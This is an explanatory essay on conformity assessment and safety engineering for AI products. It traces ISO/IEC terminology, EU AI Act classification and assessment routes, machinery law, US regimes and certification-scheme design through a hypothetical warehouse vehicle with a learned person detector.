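# Conformity assessment and engineering risk analysis for AI products

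## What conformity assessment is and what learning changes

Conformity assessment is demonstrating that a product, process, organisation or person fulfils specified requirements. The approval of lifts, medical devices and aircraft relies on it, as do many of the voluntary certificates that companies show their customers. Its vocabulary comes largely from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a short document published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). The document defines a specified requirement as a need or expectation that someone has stated, for instance in a regulation or a technical standard. The requirement can be detailed or general. Showing that a product fails its requirements also counts as conformity assessment.

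The vocabulary of conformity assessment was developed for traditional manufactured goods. It fits AI products awkwardly because they contain at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. This problem has become pressing in Europe, where the EU's AI Act requires conformity assessment before AI systems that it classes as high-risk can be sold.

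A hypothetical fleet of 100 driverless vehicles carries pallets through warehouses where people also walk. A camera on each vehicle feeds a learned detector, and the vehicle stops when the detector reports a person ahead. As a backup, a conventional laser scanner triggers the brakes when anything enters a fixed zone in front of the vehicle. Each vehicle meets a person in its path 50 times a day, 300 days a year, so the fleet has 100 × 50 × 300 = 1.5 million encounters a year. If the detector missed one person in 10,000, there would be 150 encounters a year in which only the scanner could stop the vehicle.

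### Who assesses, and what they do

The provider is the organisation that places such a product on the market under its own name and is responsible for its conformity. When the provider checks its own vehicles, ISO/IEC calls this a first-party assessment, even if the provider hires a consultant to do the checking under its control. A warehouse operator who examines the vehicles before buying them carries out a second-party assessment, because a buyer has a user's interest in the result. Assessments by consumer organisations, and by regulators acting to protect the public, are also second-party. In a third-party assessment, the assessing body is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

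Assessors can gather evidence in several ways, and separate international standards govern the bodies that offer each one. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, sets out which standard applies to each.

| Activity | What it consists of | In the warehouse example | Standard for the body that does it |
|---|---|---|---|
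| Testing | Determining a characteristic by a set procedure | Measuring how often a vehicle stops for a dummy in an aisle | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Inspection | Examining an object and judging it against detailed requirements, or against general ones by professional judgement | Checking how the laser scanner sits on the chassis | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Audit | Gathering information and evaluating objectively how far the object meets its requirements | Following changes to the training data through the provider's records | ISO/IEC 17021-1, for management systems |
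| Certification | Issuing a third-party statement of conformity | Certifying the vehicle model | ISO/IEC 17065 for products, processes and services; 17021-1 for management systems |
| Accreditation | Attesting that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent | Examining the laboratory that ran the dummy tests | ISO/IEC 17011 |

Once the evidence has been collected, someone reviews it, decides whether it demonstrates conformity, and issues a statement. The statement is a declaration if the provider issues it and a certification only if a third party does, so "self-certified" is strictly a contradiction. Surveillance repeats some of the checks at intervals to keep the statement valid. ISO/IEC cautions that the statement by itself provides no contractual or legal guarantee, which buyers tend to overlook.

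Accreditation exists to check the bodies that assess conformity. In the EU, private bodies do much of this assessment, and a single public authority in each country accredits and monitors them (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*). Jacobs and colleagues, who work for the German authority, acknowledge a standing criticism that the private bodies have contracts with the providers they assess.

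A certificate can cover a product, a process or a management system. A product certificate for the warehouse vehicle attests that this vehicle model meets stated requirements. A process certificate would cover an activity, such as how the provider collects and labels images. A management-system certificate covers how the organisation runs itself, including who is responsible for what, how staff record faults and how managers follow them up. A provider can hold a management-system certificate and still ship a poor detector. The usual mistake is to read one kind of certificate as another, which readers can avoid by checking the scope printed on the document. If the scope names a company and a site but no vehicle model or software version, the certificate does not cover the vehicle.

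There is still good reason to assess the organisation, because software has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. CEN-CENELEC report that under the older EU directives for medical devices, notified bodies (outside assessors that a member state has designated for assessments required by EU law) expected makers of software devices to submit their whole quality system for assessment, because checks on the product and its production gave too little assurance. The newer regulations dropped this obligation, but CEN-CENELEC know of no maker of software devices that has chosen a route without a full quality system assessment. A learned component strengthens the case for assessing the process, because so much of its behaviour depends on how people gathered and labelled the data.

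### Conformity and safety

A vehicle conforms if it meets stated requirements, but whether it is safe depends on what harm remains possible. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Engineers who analyse whole systems usually use "hazard" more narrowly, to mean a state of the system that can lead to harm in unfavourable circumstances, such as a vehicle moving towards a person whom neither sensor has detected.

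Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, on whether a hazardous event occurs, and on the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the warehouse, the 1.5 million encounters are the exposure, and the hazardous event is the vehicle failing to stop. A worker can still avoid the harm by hearing the motor and stepping aside. The vehicle's speed and weight largely determine how severe an injury would be.

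The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where the tolerable level is whatever a society accepts in a given context. No product is free of all risk, and the guide advises against using "safe" as a descriptive label because people take the word to mean that no risk remains. It prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", for example. The guide also ranks the ways of reducing risk. Designers should first change the design (separate aisles for people and vehicles, say), then add guards and protective devices such as the laser scanner, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. Design comes first because devices can fail, people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions.

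A product can therefore fail conformity without being dangerous, because it lacks a required label. Dangerous products can also pass. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed technical design flaws, faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond, and management failures at both Boeing and the FAA. One design flaw was in MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing and the FAA still suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations, and the committee concluded that a system that could pass such an aircraft was "fundamentally flawed".

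The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote that report, also found that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements, so by their account conformity was incomplete. If Boeing and the FAA were right that the aircraft met the regulations, the case shows that an aircraft can comply with rules that rest on a wrong assumption, here about pilots. This gap between conformity and safety predates machine learning, and MCAS contained no learned component.

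### How conventional safety engineering works

Conventional engineering narrows that gap by dividing requirements among parts and verifying each part. Suppose the warehouse vehicle travels at 2 metres per second and must stop before it reaches a person. If sensing and computing take 0.3 seconds, the vehicle covers 0.6 metres before the brakes engage. If the brakes then slow it by 2 metres per second every second, it needs another 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop. The total is 1.6 metres, and a margin of 0.4 metres brings it to 2 metres.

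One requirement on the vehicle has become several requirements on its parts. The detector must report a person at 2 metres or more, detection and computing together must take no longer than 0.3 seconds, and the brakes must achieve their deceleration with a full load. Each requirement goes to a team or supplier. Engineers test each part against its own requirement, then the assembled subsystems, then the vehicle. This process is called the V-model because diagrams of it show the requirements being divided down one arm of a V and the tests running up the other.

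Civil aviation has the strictest conformity assessment for software. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that when a software failure could cause a catastrophic accident, the standard DO-178C requires developers to trace every system requirement through the software requirements to source code and test cases, and to trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that no requirement explains counts as a certification defect even if it works perfectly. When a test fails, engineers can use this tracing to find the relevant requirement and the particular lines of code to correct.

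The weak point is at the top of the V. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, distinguishes between the actual need, the requirement that stands in for it, and the specification that engineers build to. Checking code against its specification does not show whether the specification captures the need. Fitness for purpose depends heavily on knowledge that nobody wrote down, sometimes because the client did not think it worth mentioning. For example, a warehouse manager may never tell the provider that staff crouch in the aisles to read labels on the bottom shelf.

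### What a learned component disturbs

The brake engineer can turn a requirement for the brake into a design, but the detector's developers cannot do the same with "The detector must report a person at 2 metres or more", because no one can write out what a person looks like to a camera when the person is bending, half hidden by a pallet, or carrying a box in front of the face. The developers supply labelled images in place of a specification, which leaves gaps wherever the images lack a posture or a garment. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency notes more generally that passing requirements down from system to part may not fully describe what a data-driven component does (EASA, 2026).

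The difficulty is greatest in schemes that depend on lists. *SoK* (2026) examines the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, in which a claim can be a list of supported functions and versions that the tester checks one by one. A classifier has no such list, and *SoK* treats what to claim about it, and how to check that claim, as an open problem. A provider can state a statistical requirement, for example that the detector finds 99.99% of people under stated operating conditions (the places, users, inputs and circumstances for which the product is designed). A tester can check this requirement, but must then establish whether the test cases resemble the warehouse, which is harder than establishing whether a function is present.

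Software depended on data before machine learning, too. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In Shaw's paraphrase of its first analysis, the company said it had validated the code months before and had released only data. Shaw observes that engineers validate data less often than code, although it matters as much. In a learned component, data is a central part of the design. If labellers have marked seated workers as furniture, the detector has a design fault that a review of the source code will not find.

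Tracing requirements to the implementation also fails. Zietsman quotes CoDANN II, a European study of assurance for neural networks: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". The training process and the resulting weights, the millions of numbers that fix the network's behaviour, take the place of source code, and no requirement accounts for any particular weight. Zietsman also blames random variation in outputs, but that applies more to chatbots than to this product, because a detector with fixed weights will normally give the same answer for the same image. However, a correct answer on one image guarantees little about a slightly different one. When the detector misses a crouching worker, the developers have no line of code to correct. They add pictures of crouching workers and train it again, which can change its behaviour on any image,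 including images of people it used to detect.

So repairing a learned component also creates a new version of it. *SoK* points out that the version changes whenever the weights do, which is hard to reconcile with certificates tied to a fixed version. Whether a given retraining requires a new assessment is both a legal and a technical question. Performance can also change while the software stays the same, because the surroundings have changed. Engineers call this drift, and new lighting or a new uniform may be enough to cause it.

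Road tests give a close parallel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates cars in the United States, and the dummies in its standard pedestrian test wear black shirts and blue trousers. Its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests in which researchers changed the clothes and drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a crossing dummy in the dark, with varying amounts of added light. The Honda CR-V, which had earned the rating "advanced" in the night test, did not slow at all for a dummy with reflective strips on its limbs, arranged like those on road workers' outfits. Neither did the Mazda CX-5. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every trial but one.

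| Light added to the crossing | Honda CR-V, black clothing | Honda CR-V, white clothing | Honda CR-V, reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% |
| 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% |

The table gives the CR-V's average speed reduction on low beams. With white clothing, doubling the light made the result worse, so an assessor who had tested at 10 lux could not safely have extrapolated to 20. IIHS did not establish the cause and tested only three cars. Still, the Forester's results suggest that the task was feasible and that the weakness was specific to particular products. Only a test in those clothes would have exposed it. Later tests by the motoring organisation AAA support this. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, braking systems avoided 60% of night-time impacts in 2025, against none in 2019, but the effect of high-visibility clothing, which warehouse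 staff also wear, ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection.

In response, aviation bodies are changing what they ask for. According to Zietsman, ED-324, a European standard in preparation with a target date of December 2026, shifts from complete requirements to a complete description of operating conditions, from tracing code to tracing data and models, and from exact behaviour to statistical bounds on performance. The development process also conflicts with the older rules, because teams that build learned components cycle between data, training and testing, while aviation standards call for documents at the end of each phase. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) identifies this mismatch as a recurring obstacle. It also cites a literature review that found no single certification method sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal proof, monitoring during operation,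 and limits built into the system's architecture each meet only some of the objectives.

The warehouse vehicle's laser scanner is a limit of that last kind. Engineers can specify and verify it in the ordinary way, and it can stop the vehicle regardless of the detector's output. How much it lowers the risk depends on how often both devices miss the same person, which engineers can't measure by testing each device separately.

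## Defining the product and finding which assessment the law requires

Before anyone can assess a product, the provider has to write down what it is and what it is for. Under the EU's AI Act, this description also determines which requirements apply and who checks them. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions. Authorities can read it from the instructions for use, the sales materials, the provider's statements and the technical documentation (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). A careless claim in a brochure can therefore change what the provider has to prove.

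### Writing down the product

For the warehouse vehicle, the document needs at least four elements.

| Element | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | "Improves site safety" | Detects people ahead of the vehicle so that it stops before touching them |
| Operating conditions | "Industrial environments" | Dry, level indoor aisles lit to at least 100 lux; speeds up to 2 metres per second; adult staff who stand, walk, crouch or are half hidden by a pallet |
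| Foreseeable misuse | "Use only as instructed" | Staff ride on the vehicle, stack loads that block the camera, or switch off the aisle lights at night |
| Product boundary | "The AI module" | Camera, detector, onboard computer, laser scanner, brakes, and the server that sets routes and speeds, each with its version |

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The Act's rules on risk management cover such misuse too, so providers can't rely on a warning in the manual alone to address it.

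A vague intended purpose causes problems in hazard analysis, testing and later modifications. If the document describes the setting only as "industrial environments", the people analysing hazards do not know whether to consider rain on the lens at a loading dock. Testers do not know which sites to sample, so a detection rate of 99.99% does not refer to any particular population. After release, the provider needs a new assessment for a substantial modification, which is a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. It is impossible to tell whether a change alters the purpose if the provider never fixed it. One way to find the fault early is to ask the sales, test and safety teams separately whether the vehicle may work on a covered loading dock, and to treat the document as unfinished if their answers differ.

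Vagueness can also change the product's legal class. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the materials consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help if the marketing promotes the excluded use. Suppose the brochure for the vehicles adds that their cameras show managers "how your staff really work". The Act lists monitoring and evaluating workers among its high-risk uses, so this sentence may bring the fleet under a second set of obligations. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published them in May 2026, before legislators amended the Act in July. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, gave the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version.

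The system's boundary deserves the same care, because providers have a motive to draw it narrowly. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines treat linked AI systems as one when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, so that nobody can escape the rules by splitting a system up. The warehouse provider would also gain nothing by describing the detector as a program that only labels images while another program decides when to brake, because the European Commission counts detecting a dangerous situation as a safety function in itself.

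Third-party models complicate the boundary further. The provider probably did not train its detector from scratch and may have started from another company's model, but it is still responsible for the whole vehicle. The amended Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A provider who downloads an open-source detector may therefore have to produce all the evidence about it without the supplier's help.

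A company can also become the provider of a system it did not build, for example by changing the intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider must then give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Gaps in these arrangements tend to show when an assessor asks what images the base model was trained on and the new provider has no right to that information.

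### From the product to its legal class

With the document in hand, the provider can work through the Act's classification in order:

1. Is any part of the product an AI system, meaning one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs?
2. Does a product law listed in Annex I of the Act cover the product, and does that law stand in Section A or Section B of the annex?
3. Is the AI system itself the regulated product, or a safety component of it?
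4. Does the product law require a third-party assessment because of risks to health or safety?
5. Whatever the answers so far, does the intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III?
6. Which assessment procedures does the applicable law leave open?

A system is high-risk as a product or safety component only if it meets all three conditions, on coverage, function and third-party assessment. A system with a use listed in Annex III is high-risk even if it doesn't meet those conditions, although the Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk if the provider documents its reasons. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

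Whether an AI system is high-risk can depend on whether it counts as a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law that legislators called the Digital Omnibus on AI, tightened the definition because the old one left providers unsure and risked classifying too much as high-risk. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, user assistance, automation or quality control do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

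Under the failure test, a component described as "optimisation" can still be a safety component. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. Although saving energy is not a safety function, the system is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only learns when a household wants its heating on is not a safety component, because a failure would cause only discomfort and higher bills.

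Some product laws name a category of higher-risk products but let the maker avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has requested and cited in the Official Journal. In the Commission's view, these products still meet the condition about third-party assessment, because the law subjects them to extra scrutiny either way. Conversely, the amending regulation confirms that a high-risk classification does not by itself oblige the maker to use a notified body.

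### Internal control or a notified body

Article 43 of the Act assigns the assessment procedure. Under internal control the provider assesses its own system. The alternatives involve a notified body.

| Example | Source of its AI requirements | Who assesses | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned obstacle detector in a lift door (Annex I, Section A) | AI Act, within the assessment under lift law | Whoever lift law requires | 2 August 2028 |
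| Learned person detector in a machine (Annex I, Section B) | Machinery law, once the Commission has added them | Whoever machinery law requires | By 2 August 2028 |
| Remote face identification (Annex III, point 1) | AI Act | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that ranks job applicants (Annex III, point 4) | AI Act | The provider | 2 December 2027 |

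For products under Section A, which includes toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the product law. That assessment also covers the Act's requirements and the quality management system that the Act requires. If the product law allows internal control only when the maker applies harmonised standards, Article 43 also requires the maker to have applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission issues in their place, covering every requirement the Act sets for high-risk systems. A provider whose product follows all the toy standards therefore cannot use internal control if even one AI requirement has no published standard or specification.

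Section B lists laws on cars, aircraft, trains and, since July 2026, machinery. Almost the only parts of the Act that apply to these products are its classification rule and some provisions on testing and on amending other laws. Legislators or the Commission must write the AI requirements into each sector's own rules.

According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems for the uses listed in points 2 to 8 of Annex III always use internal control. Providers of biometric systems, listed in point 1, may choose between internal control and a notified body only if they have applied the relevant standards or common specifications. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* requires a notified body if neither standards nor common specifications exist, or if the provider has applied a standard only in part. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system,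 a public supervisory authority takes the place of the notified body.

Most listed uses do not require outside assessment. According to the Act's preamble, professional certifiers have their experience in product safety, so legislators limited their role elsewhere, at least at first. Biometrics is the only exception, and another passage in the preamble warns that errors in remote identification can discriminate by age, ethnicity, sex or disability. The result is uneven, since a notified body may examine a lift door while software that scores asylum claims or exam papers can go into use without outside assessment.

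Providers of Section A products may also have to do the same work twice, because a product law may already require much of what the Act requires. The Commission must adopt delegated acts to remove such duplicates by 2 August 2027. Delegated acts are secondary laws that the Commission makes under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. These acts may limit specific obligations in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 only where the product law gives equal or better protection, and only if the overall level of protection does not fall. Until the Commission adopts them, a provider that drops a requirement as a duplicate does so at its own risk. Combining the paperwork is safer, because the Act already allows providers to cover AI risks in an existing risk or quality management system.

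### Why the dates moved

The high-risk rules were due to apply to listed uses on 2 August 2026 and to products on 2 August 2027. The amendments postponed the first date by sixteen months and the second by twelve. The European Union says this was because technical standards arrived late and national authorities and assessment arrangements were slow to be set up, which together made compliance more costly than expected. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, quotes the Commission's estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

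The Commission had proposed more flexible dates. The rules would have applied six months (for listed uses) or twelve months (for products) after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and no later than the present dates. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which the trade association CCIA Europe had also requested. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the dates tied to standards. Fixed dates let providers plan, but if the standards are late again, providers will face the same difficulty in 2027 and 2028.

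Opponents objected to the delay and to the Commission's justification for it. The consumer organisation BEUC argued that the package went far beyond targeted changes, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, with LobbyControl, called it an unprecedented attack on digital rights. Niestadt also records that the Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". That reason is hard to accept for a change that leaves people without certain protections for over a year. The objection is strongest for the listed uses. During the delay, a lift or a toy must still meet its product law, whereas hiring software is covered only by general law on data protection and discrimination.

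The amendments also let a provider keep selling units of a type and model without meeting the new rules if it lawfully placed at least one unit on the market before the relevant date and doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. The rule gives providers an incentive to leave a product unchanged, which is a problem for a learned component that may need retraining to correct a fault.

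### What the amendments did to machinery

The warehouse vehicle is a machine, so the most important law for its provider is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, explains in its *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that there is no period in which makers may choose between the two.

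The 2026 amendments moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. Business groups had lobbied for AI requirements to sit in each sector's own laws. In exchange for the move, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also reflect its articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, makers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

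Ståhl and Romani (2026), two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, criticised the move in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to detect a worker stepping out from behind boxes, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that machinery will face two years of legal uncertainty, because standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee.

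Their point about standards is sound, but the move accounts for little of the two years. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the general delay would still have postponed the Act's requirements for it until August 2028. The Machinery Regulation also has its own logging rule, which requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and the maker to keep that data for a year. The data is only for demonstrating conformity to an authority that asks for it, so the rule would not give the driver in their story a right to see it.

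The greater risk is that the delegated acts may leave out some requirements. If the acts are late, the AI requirements will apply to Section A products on 2 August 2028 but not to machinery. The list of articles the acts must reflect also omits Articles 25 and 26. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. Without Article 25, the warehouse provider cannot count on the Act to make its model supplier cooperate, so it should put documentation, test access and notice of updates into the purchase contract.

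### The warehouse vehicle on the path

The detector is an AI system, but the laser scanner is not, because it follows written rules. Machinery law covers the vehicle. The detector is also a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injury. The European Commission gives the closely similar example of a vision system that stops or slows a robot when a person enters its cell.

A provider could try to avoid this result by relying on the scanner alone for safety and describing the detector as a device for smoother driving. That could be legitimate if the scanner alone protected people well enough, but the safety analysis could not then count the detector as reducing risk. If the brochure or the analysis still presents the detector as protecting people, the description is false, and an assessor who compares the documents will notice.

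The next condition, a third-party assessment required by machinery law, is the difficult one. *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, lists six categories of product that need such an assessment. One is safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Another is machines with such a system built in, for which the assessment covers only that system. In these categories, the maker must use a notified body even if it follows harmonised standards.

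The warehouse detector stops learning before release, so whether its behaviour is "self-evolving" is disputable. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that it is, because the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from training, whether or not learning continues afterwards. Intertek sells assessments and so gains from a broad reading, but its argument has merit, because freezing the weights does not reveal which postures the detector will miss. The law's wording counts against this reading, because if every trained model counted, the words about self-evolving behaviour would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches".

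The choice between these readings determines both the assessment procedure and whether the same detector is high-risk under the AI Act. On the broad reading, the vehicle needs a notified body for its detector from January 2027, the detector is high-risk, and the coming delegated acts will apply to it. On the narrow reading, driverless trucks are not on the list of higher-risk machinery, so the provider can assess the vehicle without a notified body. The detector then does not meet the third-party condition and is not high-risk, so the delegated acts, which cover only high-risk systems, will not apply to it.

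The provider is safer assuming the broad reading until a court or the Commission settles the point. If it skips a required assessment, every vehicle it sells is unlawful, and it might discover the mistake only when an authority investigates an accident. That is worse than spending money and time on an assessment it didn't need. Whichever reading it adopts, the provider should record its reasons alongside the product's intended purpose.

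The provider must also check the fleet against the listed uses. A fleet that only detects people and stops for them falls under none of the eight areas. If the provider adds a report on which workers most often step into the vehicles' path, so that managers can judge their behaviour, the reporting function becomes a listed employment use. The AI Act then applies directly to that function from 2 December 2027, and the provider assesses it through internal control. For Section A products with a listed use, the amended Article 43 gives precedence to the product law's procedure. It has no equivalent provision for Section B products, so the provider should plan for two separate assessments.

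### Two American regimes

In the United States, who decides whether a product can be sold depends on the type of product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public agency, decides for medical devices. It reviews most AI-enabled devices through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. Novel devices and those with the highest risk go through more demanding reviews. The FDA can also authorise a plan for later changes together with the device. Because equivalence is a relative standard, a new image classifier has to be about as safe and effective as the earlier device, and it can be cleared with the same weakness.

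Road vehicle manufacturers certify that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles before sale. The agency later buys and tests some vehicles, investigates defects and can order recalls. Self-certification covers only the requirements in those standards. No federal standard for automatic pedestrian braking applied to the 2023 cars that IIHS tested, so their makers could truthfully certify models that did not slow for a dummy wearing reflective strips.

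Neither regime would cover the warehouse vehicle. In an American warehouse, federal workplace safety law places the main duties on the employer, who would have to assess a detector that someone else trained.

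## Building a certification scheme and qualifying its assessors

An American employer judging a detector trained by another company would find the task easier if a competent outsider had already examined it. A certification scheme specifies what assessors examine, which requirements they apply, and how a provider keeps or loses the certificate. Suppose a group of warehouse insurers wants to set one up for driverless vehicles with learned person detectors. In the EU, their certificate would be voluntary and could not replace a notified body's assessment where the law requires one. It also would not give a vehicle a presumption of conformity, under which a product that follows a standard cited in the Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

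### The rules of the scheme

The insurers have seven matters to settle, and each depends on the ones above it.

| Decision | A rule the insurers might write | Sign that the rule is failing |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | One vehicle model, one set of detector weights, stated operating conditions | Customers cannot tell whether it covers their vehicle |
| Requirements | Limits on missed people, by posture, clothing and light | Two assessors reach opposite results on the same vehicle |
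| Evidence | Trials on scenes the provider has not seen, plus its records on data and labelling | Vehicles pass the trials and miss people in customers' aisles |
| Who decides | A reviewer who took no part in the evaluation | The certifier has never refused anyone |
| Duration | Three years, or until the weights change outside agreed limits | Valid certificates exist for software that nobody runs |
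| Surveillance | A yearly audit, plus unannounced tests on vehicles at customers' sites | Every visit finds everything in order |
| Withdrawal | Suspension within days of a confirmed serious fault, with an entry in a public register | Operators learn of a suspension from the press |

Providers will argue most about scope. They prefer a certificate for a whole product family, because one tied to a single set of weights lapses at the next retraining. The insurers can compromise by listing in advance which changes a provider may make and which tests each change must pass. The insurers should refuse to certify "the provider's detection technology", because that would include software that hasn't been written yet.

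The rule on evidence has to account for providers gaming the tests. A provider that chooses the test scenes can choose easy ones, and if the scheme publishes its scenes, providers can train on them. The insurers therefore need scenes that providers haven't seen and a budget for replacing them. Some faults, such as a labelling team's habit of marking seated workers as furniture, never show in a trial of reasonable length, so assessors must also read the provider's records.

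Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for products under Annex I and four for the uses listed in Annex III, and the body can extend it after a reassessment. Fixed terms suit gradual changes, such as machines wearing out or organisations growing careless. But a learned component's behaviour can change within hours, so the insurers' rule also ends the certificate when the weights change.

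Scheme designers most easily neglect the rules for withdrawing a certificate. Under the Act, a notified body that finds a system no longer meets the Act's requirements must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. The provider can appeal. The insurers also have to decide what happens to the 100 vehicles on the day of a suspension. They might let the fleet continue at walking pace in aisles closed to staff, because a certifier will hesitate to suspend a certificate if the only option is to stop every vehicle.

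### Standards for the certifier

The bodies that apply the scheme's rules to providers must meet separate international standards. The choice of standards determines what an assessor is competent to judge.

ISO/IEC 17065 governs bodies that certify products, processes and services. These bodies may not design or sell the products they certify, or advise their clients on them. They must give the final decision to someone who did not carry out the evaluation, because an assessor who has worked with an engineering team for months may have come to trust the team. The standard contains no requirements for the product, so a certifier can comply with it fully while applying a poor scheme.

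ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs bodies that certify management systems. Their auditors sample records and interview staff to check whether an organisation follows its own system and whether that system meets a standard, but they do not have to test products. They return at least once a year and repeat the full audit every three years. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs.

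ISO/IEC 17029 is for bodies that check claims. If a provider states that its vehicles missed three people in 40,000 encounters last year, a verification body can establish whether that is true. If the provider forecasts the same rate for a new warehouse, a validation body can judge whether its assumptions are plausible. Either result applies to one claim at one time, so this kind of check suits a sales figure better than a product whose software will change.

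EU product laws do not specify which standard to use for the assessments they require, so the choice used to vary by country. European Accreditation's *EA Accreditation for Notification (AfN) Project* (2026) lists the consequences: accreditations that may not be comparable, doubts about competence, and unfair competition between bodies with different costs. European Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, now names one preferred standard for each legal procedure. Since April 2023, its members have had to use that standard unless the national authority publishes a different choice.

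ISO/IEC 17065 is the preferred standard for the AI Act's procedure in which a notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation, while ISO/IEC 17021-1 is preferred for the older procedure that covers quality assurance without a design examination. Experience of auditing management systems therefore does not qualify assessors to judge a design. European Accreditation acknowledges that its members still have to agree which clauses of 17021-1 apply when a body accredited to 17065 audits a quality system.

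Accreditation, like a certificate, has a limited scope. A laboratory accredited to measure electrical interference has not shown that it can test person detectors. The insurers should therefore accept only bodies whose accreditation specifically covers their scheme or its test methods. They can also check competence directly by sending two accredited bodies the same vehicle, with a person detector deliberately trained without pictures of crouching workers. A body that misses this fault needs better test scenes or staff.

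### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

The best-known AI certificate follows ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems. To earn it, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose controls, audit itself and correct what it finds. The standard sets no minimum detection rate. A provider could adopt a target of one missed person in 100, record its reasons, review the figure every quarter and still obtain the certificate, although its fleet would miss 15,000 people a year.

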